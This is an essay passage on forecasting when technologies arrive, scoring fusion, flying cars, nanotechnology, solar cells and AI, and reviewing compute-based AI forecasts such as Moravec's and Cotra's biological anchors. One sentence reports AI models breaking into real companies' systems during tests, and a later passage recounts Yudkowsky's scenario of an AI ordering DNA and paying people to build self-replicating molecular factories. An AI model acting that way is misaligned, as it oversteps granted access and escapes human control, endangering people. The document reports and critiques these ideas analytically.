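| Feature | Fusion | Flying cars | Molecular nanotechnology | Solar cells | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost per trial | Poor: a new machine takes years | Poor: a new aircraft takes years | Mixed: single reactions are quick but need rare equipment | Good: small and cheap | Mixed: hours for a small test, months for a leading model |
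| Smallest useful unit | Poor: a power station | Good: one vehicle | Unclear | Good: one cell | Good: one answer |
| Parts that must work together | Poor: very many | Poor: many | Poor: millions of atoms | Good: few | Mixed: many, but flawed versions are still useful |
| Income from early versions | Poor: almost none | Poor: a few sales | Poor: almost none | Good: since the 1950s | Good: large |
| Harm from a failed trial | Mixed: little danger, costly damage | Poor: people can die | Good so far | Good: very little | Mixed: depends on the task |

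Nanotechnology is the hardest to score. The Ottawa team could attempt the same reaction nearly 200 times, which looks promising, but K. Eric Drexler's proposed factory would need millions of such steps to work together. The smallest useful unit could be a whole factory or a single molecular sensor. A failed experiment today harms nobody, but people who worry about self-replicating machines would score the finished technology as far more dangerous.

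AI's scores vary by job, because mistakes are far more dangerous in driving than in coding. AI models have also broken into real companies' systems during tests, so even a test can do harm outside the laboratory.

Flying cars are an exception to the pattern that technologies built in small units develop quickly. They are about the size of an ordinary car, and a factory could make thousands. But Molt Taylor couldn't find enough customers for the Aerocar, and a small unit doesn't lead to more production without buyers.

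### Cases that do not fit

Training leading AI models is becoming more like developing fusion power, because each generation tends to need more chips and electricity than the last. If every generation cost three times as much as the one before, the fifth from now would cost 243 times as much as today's. The factor of three is hypothetical, but costs that keep multiplying at any steady rate eventually exceed the money available.

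AI developers have some advantages over tokamak builders. They can try ideas on small models before paying for a large one, and they can copy a trained model almost for free. But if training costs keep growing faster than revenue, AI could stall as fusion did after 1995.

Chips are another awkward case because they are among the fastest-improving products on record, even though a modern chip has billions of transistors and the factory that makes it costs billions of dollars. The factory is one large project, but it produces huge numbers of chips, and engineers can learn from each batch. Larger units don't always slow a technology down either. Offshore wind turbines grew three to four times larger in the decade after 2011, and Flyvbjerg reports that the installation time per megawatt fell dramatically.

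Fusion progressed quickly until 1995, although it had no customers and its machines were complicated. Those machines were smaller and cheaper than ITER, and several laboratories were building them at once. A technology's scores can therefore get worse as it develops, so a forecaster has to score the next step rather than the steps already taken.

Enough money can also overcome poor scores for a while. The Apollo program needed enormous rockets, millions of parts and a crew whose lives depended on them, but it put people on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. The trips remained expensive, and the landings stopped in 1972.

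### Were the features chosen after the fact?

Anyone who already knows which technologies were fast can look for features they share. If a feature has nothing to do with speed, and a coin toss decides whether each of the five technologies scores well or poorly on it, the chance that only solar cells and AI score well is 1 in 32. But someone who tried 20 such features would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that sorted all five correctly.

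In the table above, only income from early versions cleanly separates the fast technologies from the slow ones. It is also the feature most likely to be a result of success rather than a cause, because a technology can't earn much until it works. Small units tend to be cheap to test and to do little harm when they fail, so good scores on size, testing cost and harm from failure are not three independent pieces of evidence.

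The published studies have a milder form of the same problem. Malhotra and Schmidt were explaining differences in cost trends they could already see, and they called for a more systematic and replicable way of scoring technologies. Flyvbjerg's database is large, but he hand-picked many of his examples of modular success, and one is a school-building program in Nepal that he helped plan. McNerney and colleagues explain why interdependent parts should slow progress, but they tested their explanation mainly on simulated designs.

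Solar power visibly had these features from the start, but experts still underestimated it. A presentation for the energy economists' association IAEE compares the International Energy Agency's forecasts with actual growth and concludes that solar's potential "has been underestimated". Either the agency's forecasters gave too little weight to modularity, or its importance became obvious only after solar had succeeded.

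A fairer test is to score a technology before the result is known, as the ETH Zurich estimate for fusion does. By the eighth plant, after three doublings, costs should fall by 6 to 22 percent if the estimate is right, and by about half if the learning rate is 20 percent. Small modular nuclear reactors could provide an answer sooner, because they combine smaller, repeatable units with the safety demands of ordinary nuclear plants. Flyvbjerg doubts that the first ones will avoid the usual overruns, and expects that if they don't, they won't come online until the 2030s.

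For now, these features are a reason to put the chance that AI arrives late at somewhat under 50% for tasks that computers can test quickly and safely. They are a much weaker reason for optimism about tasks in which each trial is slow or a mistake is dangerous.

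## Getting an AI date from theory

Track records and learning rates come from technologies that people have already predicted or built. Some forecasters have tried to calculate AI's arrival more directly, by estimating what human-level intelligence requires and how fast engineers are approaching it. Skeptics have good reason to be wary of this approach, since K. Eric Drexler couldn't calculate when anyone would build molecular machines, even after working out a great deal about how they would work.

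### Proof by example

Advocates of all four technologies can point to something in nature that already works. The sun runs on fusion, birds fly, ribosomes assemble proteins from smaller molecules, and brains think. Each example shows that physics allows the basic process, but none helps predict when people will build the technology, because the examples were there all along. People could watch birds in 1500 as easily as in 1900, so they couldn't tell from birds which century would produce the airplane.

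The sun, birds and ribosomes also prove less than they seem to. A cubic meter of the sun's core produces less than 300 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station with the same output per cubic meter would need a core of more than three million cubic meters. The heaviest flying birds weigh about 20 kilograms, and a flying car as heavy as a large automobile would weigh a hundred times as much. Ribosomes work in water and make only proteins, which are much softer than the diamond parts Drexler wanted.

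The brain is a better example because it does the work people want from AI on about 20 watts. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, and its existence doesn't tell us how to build one.

### A requirement and a rate

To get a date, a forecaster needs to know how much of some measurable quantity the machine requires, and how fast engineers are getting more of it. If the requirement is R, the current level is C, and the level multiplies by g every year, the wait in years is:

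t = ln(R / C) / ln(g)

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig used the same idea for chess in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook. They plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the trend, which passed the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2020). IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov that year.

Chess was easy to forecast. People and programs are rated on the same scale, so Russell and Norvig knew exactly what level a program had to reach, and they were looking only two years ahead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that general machine intelligence, the target of most AI forecasts, has no such scale. Forecasters have usually used computing power in its place.

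### Counting the brain's operations

The roboticist Hans Moravec spent decades estimating how much computing power would match a brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

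Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which had about a thirtieth of that power and played chess roughly as well as Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain applied its power to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. The check is weak because nobody had measured the brain's efficiency.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gives an unusually candid account of how his dates had changed:

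| When he made the estimate | Operations per second | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | An Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | Late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but this accounts for only about ten years of the delay in his predicted date, because he had found that the cost of transistors was falling a hundredfold per decade. The change in assumed spending on the computer, from a few billion dollars to $1,000, accounts for more than 30 years. Like the American fusion planners of 1976, Moravec had given a date that depended on a huge program that nobody funded.

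Moravec's hardware forecast turned out well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, does about 80 trillion calculations a second. But a brain's worth of computing power doesn't by itself produce a mind. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations, as many as Moravec's brain-equivalent computer would perform in 32 years, yet the model was nowhere near human level.

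In *Long Live AI* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), Ray Kurzweil gave a higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected that much to cost $1,000 by around 2020. But at the price of Nvidia's RTX 3080, a popular graphics card of 2020, $1,000 bought about 43 trillion calculations a second, less than 1/200 of what he expected.

Kurzweil knew that AI needed more than hardware, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he conceded that whether the software would be ready was more controversial. He argued that brain scanners were improving exponentially, so scientists would have good models of most of the brain by about 2025. AI developers made the rapid progress he expected, but by training large networks on text, without such models, so his argument about software was wrong.

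He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge can't tell it from a person. He expected a "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind the second date. By Kurzweil's figures, the computers that people buy in a single year will match the computing power of all living human brains in the early 2030s, and exceed it a billionfold in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the singularity should require the billionfold excess. Without that requirement, the same calculation gives a date more than ten years earlier.

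### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote the most thorough attempt to turn brains into a date. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. The condition she had to solve for was:

operations needed with 2020 methods / improvement in methods since 2020 = dollars spent × operations per dollar

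For the first quantity, she used six estimates from biology, called anchors. The table gives their medians and weights as listed in Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*. The last two columns apply the waiting-time formula, starting from GPT-3's 10²³ operations in 2020, with two growth rates for "effective compute". Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run, adjusted for improvements in methods.

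| Anchor | Operations | Weight | Date at 3.6x a year | Date at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| Training a brain-like network, with feedback within minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
| Training a brain-like network, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
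| Training a brain-like network, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. A network needs more computation to train when feedback on whether a change helped takes longer to arrive.

Her own dates were later than those in the 3.6x column because she expected growth to slow. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest country's economy. These assumptions gave about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 47 percent before 2050. She settled on a median of 2050.

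Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that Cotra expected. She was fairly close on spending and prices but greatly underestimated how fast methods would improve. Relying mainly on one study of image recognition, she expected them to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Their efficiency has instead roughly tripled each year. Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

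By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's help with its own development, gave a date of 2043. When the analyst John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

Some critics had seen the model's weak points. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two guesses, such as the one about methods. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research thought the model was overconfident because it gave several important inputs single values instead of ranges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, rejected the whole approach because he didn't trust the anchors and expected researchers to find a new kind of AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such new kind of AI had appeared by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was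 right to expect AI before the 2050s.

This is a good record for a theory with such odd inputs, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the forecast is unconfirmed and nobody knows which biological anchor is closest. The lowest anchor was probably too low, because at the measured growth rate developers passed it around 2025 without producing transformative AI. AI Futures Project has since used METR's measurements of AI time horizons, instead of biology, to estimate how much effective compute an automated programmer would need.

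### Why a millionfold error can be harmless

The largest anchor, or estimate of the training compute required, is ten trillion times the smallest, but at the measured growth rate compute would reach them less than 13 years apart. An error in the estimate moves the date by the logarithm of the error factor divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold error moves the date by ln(1,000,000) / ln(4), or about ten years.

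| Yearly growth | Tenfold error | Thousandfold error | Millionfold error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (doubling every two years) | 7 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| 4x | 1.7 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10.7x | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |

A forecaster can therefore know very little about the requirement and still get a useful date, as long as growth is fast and continues. Continued growth is the harder condition to meet. If the computation used in the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it will be about a million times greater in ten years. Even if the price of computation halves every two and a half years, spending on that run has to rise 65,000-fold. A run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $65 trillion, about twice what the American economy produces in a year. Better methods could make up for some of the shortfall in spending, but nobody has a theory of how long methods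 will keep improving.

The formula gives the wrong date if growth stops, as it did in fusion. Every input was available for fusion's triple product, including the value required for ignition, which physicists had calculated from well-tested physics. In 1995, extrapolating from the previous quarter century of growth would have predicted that the record would reach that value in about 1998.

But the triple product had been rising because governments kept building better machines. When they stopped, the yearly growth factor fell to 1. The formula divides by the logarithm of that factor, which was now zero, so it no longer gave a date. A forecaster using it in 1995 would have been wrong by decades, despite knowing the requirement for ignition far better than anyone now knows the requirement for human-level AI. For AI, a forecast of when companies will stop building larger data centers may be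 more useful than a better estimate of the brain's computation.

### An argument that it can't be done

Theory can also suggest that human-like AI will never arrive, or at least not for a very long time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a computer could therefore do it in principle. But they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's reply to such claims, that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and argue that making human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows too fast as situations become more complex. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

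They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program that is slightly better than chance at picking something a person might do. In symbols, for a situation s, the program's answer A(s) has to satisfy:

Pr[A(s) is human-like] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

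Here |B| is the number of possible behaviors, |B_s| is the number of those behaviors a person might show in that situation, and ε is a small margin.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could use it to solve a different puzzle, which is to tell whether a short program predicts every answer in the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They would run the method on the data and test the resulting program on fresh data. If it beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. But the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown that, on standard assumptions, this puzzle is intractable, so the fast method can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI resembling a human mind is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and that current systems are "decoys".

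Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof requires its method to learn from almost any data that a computer can generate quickly, while Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behavior, which is highly structured. Chess players, for example, follow the rules of chess. Data scrambled by a cryptographic code can be impossible to learn from, but nobody has shown that the same is true of human behavior.

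He adds that the same proof would show that computers can't learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, though they learned to do this years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Computers succeeded with photographs partly because engineers chose networks that suit the structure of images. A valid proof would have to show that no available network suits human behavior.

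Defenders could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can follow any algorithm, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy answers that people do this with pen and paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) supports the general worry that the hardest cases in such proofs may be so hard to find that they never come up in practice.

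This reply defeats the proof but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, doesn't show that anyone can build human-level AI. Even a repaired proof would apply only to AI that imitates people. A chess program beats every human player without playing the moves a person would, and an AI could transform the economy without resembling a human mind.

### Claims that still rest on possibility

Forecasters' claims about AI have very different kinds of support. The table sorts some of these claims by whether anyone has the two numbers needed for a date.

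| Claim | Required level | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI will complete month-long coding tasks by late 2027 | About 170 hours on METR's scale | Yes |
| Human-level AI will arrive when training runs are large enough | Guesses that span a factor of ten trillion | Yes |
| AI will improve itself extremely fast | Unknown | Only for the early speed-up |
| AI will become far more intelligent than people | No agreed scale | None for general intelligence |
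| AI will design molecular nanotechnology | A machine that can build other machines | None |

Fusion is the closest precedent for the first two claims, because both claims extend a trend that could stop if the next step costs too much. Flying cars show that a machine can work for decades without many people using it. AI researchers also seem to expect a long gap between a machine working and its wide use. In a survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

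The other three claims have more in common with Drexler's nanotechnology, but serious people plan for some of them anyway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's working assumptions, which include that no fundamental obstacle would stop AI at the human level and that it is plausible that AI research done by AI will set off runaway acceleration. Both assumptions are reasonable grounds for precautions, but neither includes a date.

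Very fast self-improvement is the closest of the three to having one, because METR has estimated how much AI was speeding up research at one company in October 2026. The claim that progress will then explode depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose AI's ability doubles in the first year:

| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
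|---|---|
| Half as long | 2 years |
| 10 percent shorter | 6.5 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 10 percent longer | 16 years |

A small change in this ratio matters a great deal, whereas even enormous errors would move Cotra's dates relatively little. Establishing the ratio would take several measurements of the speed-up over time. Waiting for chips or experiments would also set a minimum time for each doubling. If that minimum were three months, the fastest case would take three and a half years instead of two.

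Physics probably allows intelligence far beyond the human level. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on food, and its cells signal far more slowly than transistors switch, so it would be surprising if evolution had reached the physical limit. AI already surpasses everyone at chess and has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. But nobody knows how much better a much more intelligent system would be at running a company or curing a disease, where some of the difficulty comes from missing information.

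Yudkowsky's best-known argument, which he repeated in *AGI Ruin* (2022), combines this claim with Drexler's. Ribosomes show that molecules can build molecular machines. An AI far better than people at predicting how proteins behave could design proteins that assemble themselves into a simple factory. It could order the DNA for them from a DNA synthesis company, and persuade or pay someone to mix the ingredients. That factory would then build better ones. Yudkowsky thinks a much smarter mind would also need far fewer experiments, because it would learn more from each.

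The usual reply is that experiments take time, however clever the experimenter is. For example, the Ottawa nanotechnology team couldn't reliably calculate a difference of 0.06 electronvolts between two bonds. At room temperature, an error that size can change the ratio of two reactions' speeds about tenfold. A more intelligent designer could calculate more accurately or choose reactions with wider margins, but would still have to check that the molecules behaved as expected.

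AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives both sides some support. It can predict in minutes a shape that used to take a laboratory months or years to work out. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of experiments on building with single molecules.

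A date for AI-designed nanotechnology would depend mainly on how many rounds of designing, making and testing the AI needs, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. If each round takes a week, ten rounds in sequence would take under three months, and 1,000 would take 19 years. Robots could reduce the number of rounds by testing thousands of designs at once, but they couldn't run a test that depends on a result they don't have yet. The long delay in nanotechnology is only a partial guide to the date, because for most of that time hardly anyone was running the experiments.
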